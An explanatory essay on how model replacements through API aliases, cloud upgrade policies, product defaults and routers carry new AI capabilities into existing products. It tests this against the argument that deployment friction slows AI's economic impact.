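# How new AI model capabilities spread through existing API integrations

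## The claim that slow deployment softens sudden gains in AI

Many software products send their users' requests to an AI model that another company runs. For example, a firm with no model of its own might build a customer-support tool for an online shop. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the tool adds the order record and a page of standing instructions on tone and refunds, then sends all the text over the internet to the model's provider. The reply comes back within seconds. The tool shows it in the chat window or, if the reply includes a refund request, passes that request to the shop's payment system.

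The tool reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request goes to an endpoint, which consists of a network address and a model name. The integration is everything that connects the model to the product: the code, the standing instructions (the prompt), the order data, the payment tool, the permission to issue refunds and the chat window. Most of the developer's work goes into the integration, where the model's name takes up one line.

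The line that names the model is easy to change. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the AI company Anthropic, lists the name claude-fable-5-2 for a model released in November 2026. A shop whose tool ran on an older Claude model can replace the old name with the new one, and the next customer's question goes to the new model. In a model replacement like this, the model that answers the product's requests changes while the rest of the integration stays the same. Sometimes the provider makes the change and the shop does nothing. This ease is in tension with a common expectation that new AI abilities will reach the economy slowly because deploying them is hard.

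### The size of a jump

A capability jump is a gain between successive models that is large compared with the earlier trend. A recent one appears in results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in several steps.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The fields include 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals who did them a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost a mean of $632.60 (median $200). An agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the project counts as automated if most of them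 judge that the agent met the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept the result.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 1.7%. Many of the failures were crude. Mazeika and colleagues found that more than a third of the deliverables were incomplete and about one in six had corrupted files. Some videos lasted seconds when they were supposed to last minutes.

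Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). On the same index, Anthropic reported 41.3% for the new model, against 21.3% for its own Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, the new model's direct predecessor. On these figures, the best score rose nineteen points over about a year and several models, then another twenty with a single release. Anthropic also cut the standard API price by a fifth, so developers who moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 paid less for the better model.

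The jump was uneven, however. In the same table, Fable 5.2's score in simulated robotics rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, while its score on one test of office work rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. A high score on freelance projects also does not make a model reliable enough to employ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This is compatible with the freelance result, since an agent that scores 41.3% still fails well over half of its commissions. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team, so it is a poor guide to how much a support tool would improve. It does show that the ability to do commissioned digital work can double between one model and the next.

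### The friction argument

Deployment friction is the work, cost, delay and resistance between a model's existence and its effects in use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made an influential case for its importance in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. "Normal" in their usage does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They restated the thesis later that year in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the friction argument runs roughly like this:

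1. A new capability brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, and not at the moment when a laboratory develops it.
2. Between the capability and its effects on society lie several stages. Somebody has to build a product, people have to take it up and learn to use it, and organisations, laws and habits have to change around it.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the technology, in human learning, safety requirements, institutions and law.
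4. A more capable model does not remove the outside limits.
5. So even a sudden jump in capability has a gradual impact.

The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise. If better models could remove the obstacles to their own use, a jump in capability would speed up every later stage and the conclusion would not follow. In *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts newsletter article that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, Steve Newman suggests two objections that believers in faster change might raise to this premise. The first is that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to rearrange the job around the machine. The second is that a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt the technology at once, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws, and push more cautious competitors out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to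 the second objection that existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and fear of liability would restrain the bold adopters as well.

If the argument is sound, a new release, good or bad, is not evidence for or against it. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers of AI as Normal Technology that the disappointment was no reason to agree with them and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. They predict that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The leap on the Remote Labor Index therefore does not by itself count against their thesis, but large effects soon after such a leap would.

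Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments and firms need to worry less about the speed of AI development, because the long road from capability to impact gives them many chances to intervene. That conclusion depends on friction providing that time. Their safety argument is largely separate. It rests mainly on the claim that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving those systems the right goals, so a reader can accept the economic argument and reject this one.

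### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan's slide presentation of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* starts from the theory of how innovations spread and divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Each stage has a typical measure and its own factors that slow it down.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Yardstick | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
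| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

For the shop, the methods stage ends with a new language model, and the products stage ends with a support tool that works with real customers. During early adoption, staff spend months learning which queries they can leave to the tool. Adaptation begins when the shop reorganises its support department around the tool, or when a court has to decide who is responsible for a refund that the model promised by mistake.

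New methods come slowly partly because of how research communities behave, since a field in which most people pursue one approach may be slow to find another. Narayanan also argues that AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and has to learn by doing, which makes progress in the laboratory depend on the pace of use outside it. Second Thoughts illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of practice against itself to surpass every human chess player. Self-driving cars took two decades, because each improvement had to be tested on real roads before engineers could gather the data for the next. Self-driving cars seem the weaker comparison for work done on a computer, since the best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year, although the labs may well have learned from their customers'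 use during that time. The friction argument does not depend on this feedback loop, because its conclusion concerns what happens after a capability exists.

At the products stage, a test score is weak evidence of usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A tool that answers well nine times and invents a refund policy the tenth may be worse for a shop than a plain search box. This complaint has less force against the Remote Labor Index, because its projects are commissions that clients paid for. It still applies in part, because an evaluator who spends about eleven minutes on a finished file has an easier task than a firm that must trust the next thousand files unseen.

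Early adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. The essay, as quoted by Second Thoughts, cites a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and the corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are now more than two years old and describe people typing into chatbots, before agents could take on whole projects, but the number of users is still a poor measure of how much work has changed.

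Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital has good reason to test the next version slowly, whatever its maker claims. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

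Adaptation has no natural pace. Individual users change predictably, but a reform that many parties must agree on can stall for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that earlier software has already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up. The remaining bottleneck is often a regulation or some other outside constraint, and AI tends to speed up other parts of the job. If the shop's warehouse takes four days to process a return, a support tool that answers in two seconds instead of ten makes little difference to the customer.

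### The example of factory electrification

Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts drove machines on several floors around it, all at the same speed. According to History News Network, the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo and left the rest of the building alone. Productivity barely improved until businesses redesigned the whole factory on a single floor, where they could arrange the machines in the order the product moved through them.

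Factories took decades to switch from steam to electricity. Steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983), and electric motors reached about 78% only in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". His explanation, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, is that engineers had already foreseen what electricity could do for factories, but it did not pay owners to scrap serviceable plants built for steam or water power. An IMF article (2025) reports that the historian Nicholas Crafts found a similar delay for steam, whose gains came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first such a small part of the economy.

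The most relevant detail for the friction argument is that factory owners put the dynamo where the old engine had been and kept everything around it. Developers do very nearly the same thing when they replace a model, and the factory owners gained almost nothing from the change until they rebuilt their factories.

The comparison can also be used against the argument. The dynamo drove the same belts that the steam engine had driven, while a new model may do things through the same chat window that the old one could not do at all. By the time the new model arrives, the shop has already built its tool and connected it to the order records and the payment system. The staff know how to work with it, the lawyers have approved it, and customers are used to it. The products stage and early adoption, and perhaps some of the adaptation, may therefore be complete before the new model is. On this objection,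 the shop did the slow work of integration when it installed the first model, and any new ability that fits the existing integration could reach customers almost as suddenly as it appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the deployment of new capabilities is now instantaneous, but they deny that deployment amounts to diffusion, the spread of actual use together with the changes in work and organisation that use requires.

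## How the model inside a product is replaced

How soon a product gets a new model depends on who or what selects it. This may be the provider, the cloud company that hosts the model, the maker of the product, an administrator at the customer's firm, the user or routing software, and their timetables differ widely.

### One request, field by field

When a customer asks the shop where a parcel is, the support tool sends the provider a structured text with four main fields.

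| Field | What the shop's tool sends | After a model replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A name, such as gpt-5.5 | Another name, such as gpt-5.6 |
| Instructions | The standing page on tone and refunds | No change |
| Input | The customer's question and the order record | No change for the same question |
| Tools | A list of permitted actions, each with a name, a description and the details it needs (for a refund, an order number and an amount) | No change |

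The model cannot move money by itself. In its reply, it can only name the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The shop's own code checks these before using the payment system, and the access key for that system never leaves the shop. A new model therefore starts with the same permissions as the old one.

Some changes do not appear in the request, because developers leave many optional settings blank and the provider may choose different defaults for each model. When GPT-5.5 reached developers in April 2026, it defaulted to medium reasoning effort, and it handled images in a new way if the request did not specify a detail setting, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

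On some services, even the name in the request stays the same when the model changes. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. A customer creates a deployment, gives it any name and uses that name in its requests. The model and its version are settings in Azure. In an example from Microsoft's *Working with models*, a deployment with "gpt-4o" in its name switches to GPT-4o mini and keeps its old name, so the code that sends the requests doesn't change.

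### Aliases and pinned versions

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version without the developer changing anything. A pinned version is a model name that refers to one fixed version until the provider retires it. A developer who uses an alias lets the provider decide when to replace the model, while one who uses a pinned version keeps that decision until the version is retired.

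OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for the model that currently runs in ChatGPT. OpenAI released or updated it on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, so a product that used this name may have run on four versions in three months. The developer did not have to change anything, and the changelog gave no advance warning because it lists changes only after OpenAI has made them. Although this is the fastest route for new capabilities to reach a product, OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use and offers chat-latest to developers who want to try the latest improvements.

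Many aliases cover a narrower range of models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had separate names for the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and it redirected each name only to newer versions of the chat model. The name gpt-5.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable and most expensive of the three models OpenAI released together in July. Developers still had to edit the name to move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

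Results can change even when a developer pins a product to one version of a model. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the software that prepares images for GPT-5.4. It told developers that some results might improve and that they didn't need to do anything.

### Azure's three upgrade policies

Azure turns the choice between moving and staying into a setting. Each standard deployment, the kind without reserved capacity, follows one of three policies.

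| Policy | When the model changes | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | Within two weeks after Microsoft makes a new version the default | Azure moves the deployment to the current default, if it has not done so already |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | When the current version reaches its retirement date | Azure moves the deployment to the current default |
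| NoAutoUpgrade | Only when the customer changes it | The deployment stops working and returns errors |

Azure's default setting is OnceCurrentVersionExpired, which replaces the model only when its current version expires. A customer who wants to prevent automatic replacement has to choose NoAutoUpgrade, at the risk that the product will eventually fail.

Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. It emails account owners, posts alerts and lists upcoming retirements in a public table. Customers can try the new version immediately in a separate deployment, and after an upgrade they can return to the previous major version until it retires. In a 2025 edition of its retirement rules, Microsoft also promised customers 60 days to try a newly released model before any automatic upgrade to it, so even the fastest upgrade policy would move them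 to it about two months after its release.

Azure customers with provisioned deployments, who reserve processing capacity in advance, get no automatic upgrades and have to start the move to a new model themselves. Azure can then shift all their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes while the deployment keeps answering requests. More cautious customers can set up a second deployment beside the old one and move the traffic across at their own pace. Provisioned customers are presumably among the heavier users, so a good deal of Azure's traffic may move to a new model only when someone at the customer decides to move it.

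In Azure Government, the separate cloud for American public bodies, a deployment stays on its old version if the new one is not available in the same region and deployment type. In the commercial cloud, Microsoft upgrades deployments on schedule and installs the new version in any region that lacks it. Other companies often give each generation of a model a new name. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, replaced both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Switching to a newly named model can also require a newer version of the API.

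### GPT-4o and the force of a retirement date

When a provider retires a model, requests to it fail, so every product that used it needs another. Azure customers faced this in 2026 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in May 2024. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, contains the notice they received. The notice set March 31 as the retirement date for the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o and March 9 as the date GPT-5.1 would become their replacement. Azure would upgrade standard deployments that had automatic upgrading enabled in the weeks before retirement, somewhat earlier than the general documentation implies. A product built on GPT-4o and then left unchanged could therefore be running on GPT-5.1, a model from the next generation, by the end of March.

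Not everyone found the notice clear. In *Azure OpenAI gpt40 auto-upgrade and retirement*, posted on the same forum in February, Shah (2026) asked whether one type of deployment would move off GPT-4o in March or stay on it until October. A Microsoft moderator explained the upgrade policies within the hour but gave no date for Shah's deployment.

Other customers had to change the model themselves. Kore.ai runs a platform on which firms build AI assistants, and some of those firms had connected GPT-4o through their own integrations. In *Action Required*, a notice on its community forum, Kore.ai told them to make the change in Azure's control panel. One option it suggested was moving to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gave them six more months because Azure would retire that version on October 1. According to the IT services company Private DevOps, Microsoft would not extend the date.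 Azure would upgrade standard deployments region by region, while provisioned deployments and those on NoAutoUpgrade would start to return an error code that means "gone".

Retirement limits how long a product can keep using an old model, but the replacement need not be the newest one. The version of GPT-5.1 that took over in March dated from November 2025, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 to developers on March 5. The firms that did nothing received a large improvement in one step, several months after it first became available.

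### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the power of the default

Users of a product often never see the name of the model inside it. The product's maker picks a default model, and a new default can reach every user at once. Microsoft has changed the default model several times in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs.

Microsoft began adding GPT-5 to its chat window on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Microsoft (2025) told administrators they did not need to do anything, but at first users had to switch GPT-5 on with a toggle. By early December it was the default for everyone, according to Microsoft (2025), which also announced a menu for choosing how long the model should think.

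Microsoft then added a competitor's models, Claude, to parts of Copilot in September 2025, and by May 2026 Claude was the default in Excel and PowerPoint, according to the trade publication IDM. Microsoft described the change more narrowly. It told organisations in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom that, from May 4, a setting making Anthropic's models available in Excel and PowerPoint would be on unless an administrator turned it off, according to the notice reproduced in the IT firm itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. Microsoft adds in its documentation that the setting lets Copilot use these models by default when it writes or revises content. The safest reading is that Copilot would use Claude without anyone asking for it, but not necessarily for every request.

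The preference changed again two months later, on July 9, 2026, the day GPT-5.6 was released with the US government's approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) said the new model would take over in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork (Copilot's workspace for long, multi-step tasks). IDM noted that Microsoft had not said whether this reversed the Claude defaults from May, so "preferred" and "default" may not mean the same thing.

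Microsoft built its Cowork product in close collaboration with Anthropic. At launch, it ran on Claude in the same harness as Anthropic's own Cowork product. The preferred model in Microsoft's version is now GPT-5.6, from Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, but it also wanted to send some requests through OpenAI's API. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told administrators on July 9 that this option was off and would turn on automatically for eligible customers on July 24. Administrators who objected had only fifteen days to select "No users". If nobody at an eligible firm read the notice, the firm's prompts could go to OpenAI's servers from July 24.

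Changes like these have become routine. Jared Spataro, who heads Microsoft's marketing of AI at work, said in March that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". Microsoft's announcements suggest that it adds models even more often. Between July 2 and September 22, 2026, Copilot gained Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 followed on November 20, three days after its release, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026). Eligible users got GPT-6.2 Sol in all the main office programs, but most could use GPT-6.2 Astra only in Cowork and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents.

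### Menus, and who has to open them

Most of these additions went into a menu, which spreads a model more slowly than a default does because users have to select the model themselves. Office Watch's *Claude’s Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* found that Excel offered an automatic setting, two GPT models and three Claude models, while Word and PowerPoint did not yet have the newest Claude Opus. A user's choice may also be temporary. SLU's *Try Claude*, a help page for university staff and students, says that Copilot returns to its default model when a session with Claude ends, so people who want Claude have to select it again each time.

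In a workplace, an administrator often decides which models appear in the menu. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, sells a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. GitHub began offering GPT-5.5 in the assistant on April 24, 2026, the same day OpenAI opened the model to developers, but programmers on business accounts could not use it until an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2026). The same rule applied when GitHub added GPT-5.6 on its release day, July 9 (GitHub, 2026).

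GitHub reversed the rule that summer, turning new models on by default unless administrators opted out. On July 30, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) gave administrators 28 days' notice of the change and a single control for opting out of all new models. Enforcement began on August 26 and reached all accounts by September 1, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026). The change did not override administrators' existing choices to allow or block particular models.

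The new rule applied to GPT-6 Astra in early September and to GPT-6.2 on November 17. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) describes a gradual rollout across ten versions of the assistant, from code editors to mobile phones, in which business accounts receive the models automatically unless an administrator has opted out. An administrator who did nothing would therefore have blocked GPT-5.6 in July but allowed GPT-6.2 in November. The change removed the need for an administrator's approval, but programmers still had to select the new model from the menu.

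Models with openly published weights, such as DeepSeek's, are exceptions to this rule and stay off until an administrator turns them on. The same is true of models not covered by GitHub's data retention agreement, and GitHub gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example. GitHub was also considering whether to require every administrator to make an explicit choice, so these defaults may change.

Products drop old models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, to developers in January 2026. On May 1, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) set June 1 as its last day in Copilot and suggested GPT-5.3-Codex instead. For firms that want more stability, GitHub (2026) promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex for twelve months from its launch, under the label "long-term support". GitHub also made GPT-5.3-Codex the base model, in place of the older GPT-4.1.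 The base model serves organisations that have not yet approved any other, so firms that had reviewed no models also got a newer one.

### Routers

A router is software that chooses a model for each request. From its first day with GPT-5, Microsoft 365 Copilot used a router to send each prompt either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. GitHub's router, Copilot Fusion, became generally available on October 28, 2026. It appears in the menu beside the ordinary models, but a programmer who selects it picks a level of effort (Standard, High or Max), and the router chooses the model.

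GitHub (2026) describes three ways Fusion can handle a task. Often one model does all the work. In a "cascade", an efficient model writes an answer and another model judges it. If the answer is not good enough, a stronger model starts over. In a "critique", one model writes a draft, a second comments on it and the first revises it. When a task uses several models, the programmer pays for each at its usual rate.

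GitHub decides which models Fusion can use. On November 17, it added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the Max level, GPT-6.1 Terra to High and Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to Standard (GitHub, 2026). Programmers who had already selected Fusion did not have to do anything to get them. Administrators can remove a model from Fusion or block it altogether, but since August most new models have been enabled by default. Administrators can also make Fusion the default for their staff, and Fusion can then use a new model on the firm's code without anyone at the firm having made a decision about that model.

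Routers do not always favour the newest model. GPT-6.2 entered GitHub Copilot's menu on the same day as these additions but was not among them. Cost is one reason to hold a model back. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) reports a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Fusion Max cost $5.59 per task, against $11.42 for Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. Fusion scored two points lower. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, it solved 71.2% of tasks, 5.4 percentage points more than Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and cost 88% less than Fable 5.2.

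An engineer at the telephone company AT&T, quoted in GitHub's announcement, attributes some of the savings to automatic model selection. Developers there used to choose a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back for everyday work, but Fusion Standard now selects a model for each task. A router can therefore introduce a new model without users choosing it, while still sending most of their requests to other models. In a product with a router, the effect of a capability jump depends on how many requests the router classifies as hard enough to justify the new model's price.

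### Switching between companies

A developer who moves a product from OpenAI to Anthropic has to change the format of its requests as well as the model name. The two companies use different field names, and their models return tool requests in different forms, so the developer would also have to rewrite part of a tool written for OpenAI's format.

Shared formats reduce this work. In January 2026 OpenAI announced Open Responses, an open specification, based on its own request format, for software that works with models from several providers. Shared formats also make it easier to change hosts. Since June 1, developers have been able to use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock through an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A product written for OpenAI's servers therefore needs few changes beyond a new address and access key.

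A gateway is a program between the product and the providers that solves the same problem. It receives every request in one format, looks up which provider should get it, translates the fields, adds the right access key and translates the reply. The shop can then switch providers by changing a setting, which takes about as much effort as changing versions. A gateway can also act as a router by choosing a model for each request.

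GitHub handles the differences between model providers for users of GitHub Copilot. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, told Observer that Copilot customers are not tied to one family of models and do not have to change the interface they work in. However, older versions of Copilot may handle the differences less well. When GPT-5.4 was released in March, GitHub (2026) urged users to update because the prompts and settings for the model worked best in the latest versions.

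Translation works best for features that the companies' models share. GPT-5.6 introduced features such as reasoning that carries over between requests and a way for the model to call tools from within a program. A product built around these would need new code and new tests before it could run on a model without them.

When a product switches models, its contracts are harder to adapt than its API requests. Microsoft had to accept Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, before Anthropic's models could work inside Microsoft 365 Copilot as they do now. When the May setting took effect, European customers' requests to Claude left the zone in which Microsoft otherwise keeps their data. In Word, Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK but turned it on elsewhere, although the software was the same (Microsoft,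 2026).

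## Which new abilities pass through an unchanged product

If a shop's support tool switches to a model that writes better code, can work on its own for a day and understands video, a customer who asks about a parcel will notice little of this. The tool still sends the model the question and the order record, offers it the same few actions and shows the reply in the same chat window.

A new ability passes through an unchanged product only if it fits within four limits that the product places on its model. First, the model can use only the inputs the product supplies, such as a question, a file or an image. Second, beyond writing a reply, it can act only through the tools the developer has connected, and only within those tools' permissions. Third, it can act, see the result and act again only a limited number of times. Developers often set this limit as a length of time or a number of tokens,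 the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text. Fourth, the product accepts only certain outputs, such as a chat reply or a correctly completed refund request.

### Bug-finding, long projects and video

Some programming teams use an assistant that reads the firm's whole codebase and comments on every proposed change. A new model that finds bugs the old one missed needs no extra input, because the old model received the same code. It also needs no new permissions, and it can report the bugs in ordinary comments. The team therefore gets nearly all of the gain as soon as the new model does its first review. The exception is bugs that appear only when the program runs. If the assistant can't run code, the new model may flag a possible bug of this kind but can't confirm it.

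The same model adds much less to an autocomplete feature, which suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types. The feature sends only the text around the cursor, needs a reply within a fraction of a second and accepts one line. The new model may complete that line a little better, but most of the bugs it could find are in code it never receives, and the feature gives it no way to report any it does find.

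A model's ability to work autonomously for long periods mostly doesn't pass through a chat window without tools. A model that could spend a day building and testing a program can only write a reply and wait for the next message. A determined user can recover some of this ability by running the code and pasting error messages back into the chat, but the work then goes only as fast as the user can copy and paste.

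A model's new ability to understand video makes no difference to the shop until customers can attach recordings in its chat window. Without that option, a customer cannot show the model how a blender leaks. The change needed may be small, perhaps a button, a field in the request and a rule about how long to keep customers' recordings.

An ability can also fit within every limit of the product and still go unused. The shop's new model might be able to draft a strong complaint to the courier from the order record it already receives, and the chat window could display the letter without any change. But nobody gets a letter if no customer thinks to ask for one and the standing instructions do not mention it. This is a diffusion problem, and it can disappear without any engineering once a few customers discover that the model can write these letters.

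### Gains inside a fixed harness

These cases follow from how products work, but they do not show how large the gains are. To measure the gains, researchers have to change the model and keep the harness the same, as developers do when they replace a model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models ran in one simple harness with the same prompts and budgets. The study counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts.

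Later model generations had more tasks within reach on all five main benchmarks and on a set of hacking puzzles that the institute had given to an overlapping group of models. The gains varied widely. In a regression that controlled for task difficulty, the coefficient for model generation was 0.63 in expert mathematics, 0.25 in command-line work and 0.035 in repairs to real software. These coefficients show where the gains were larger or smaller, but they are not average gains in percentage points. The mathematics result is based on only twelve problems.

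Two of the benchmarks gave the models no tools, so they are a reasonable stand-in for the plain chat window. The coefficient was 0.19 for expert questions from many subjects and 0.10 for medical conversations. Chat window users therefore get some of a new model's knowledge and judgement, even though the model can't run and test programs there. But the test conditions were easier than in most products, because models could submit several answers to the same question and, in half of the attempts, learned whether each answer was right.

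*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan, the best-known proponents of the friction argument, both worked on it. The team used CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published study and has to reproduce one of its results. They ran successive OpenAI models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own command-line harness, at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 solved 33 tasks, GPT-5.1 34, GPT-5.2 37, GPT-5.3-Codex 38 and GPT-5.4 37. An upward trend is plausible, but with so few tasks, no difference between consecutive models is clearly distinguishable from chance.

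*PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests agents on long multilingual workflows and includes the same upgrade, from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, in two harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects older results comparing models on software repair.

A newer model can also score lower than its predecessor in the same harness. In February 2026, the team behind the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench ran the current models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives every model a command line and little else. Willison (2026) pointed out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5. The gap was about six tasks out of 500.

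| Work | Harness (unchanged) | Model replacement | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research | Codex CLI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Reproducing research | CORE-Agent | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Reproducing research | Claude Code | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| Reproducing research | OpenCode | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
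| Multilingual workflows | Claude Code | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 92.3% |
| Multilingual workflows | Codex | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Software repair | SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 49.0% | 73.2% |
| Software repair | mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Software repair | mini-SWE-agent | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 75.6% |

Most of these replacements improved the result without any work on the harness. The two gains of about 24 points each span more than one generation and a move from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line to its larger Opus line, so they are not typical of a single upgrade. On research tasks, Opus 4.6 solved seven more than Opus 4.5 in one harness, one more in another and the same number in a third. Different settings may explain part of this variation, since in OpenCode the older model used extended reasoning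 and the newer one did not. Even so, the gain users get depends on the product's harness, which its developer may have built for a different model.

### When the harness holds the model back

Nadgir and colleagues found that, at the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the research tasks in Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source harness. A developer who tried GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that it was much worse than GPT-5 in Codex CLI.

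Two patterns in the logs may explain why CORE-Agent hampered GPT-5.4 so badly. In that harness, GPT-5.4 often tried to read the answer from a picture of a chart (56% of the time, against 1% in Codex CLI). This worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon a study's code and write their own version. Across all the harnesses, such rewrites succeeded 67.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for targeted repairs. CORE-Agent did not hamper every new model, since it was also the harness in which Opus 4.6 got every task right.

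Sometimes only a product's token limit holds back a new model. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on the mathematics problems from one million tokens to ten million, the average score rose by almost twelve points. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued to benefit. A limit that barely affects the two oldest models can therefore hide part of what their successors can do. The developer can quickly raise the limit if somebody notices the problem and agrees to pay for the extra tokens. On software repair, nearly doubling an already generous limit added only 0.3 points, and the medical conversations needed very few tokens. Newer models also solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, so a new model may be able to do more within an old limit.

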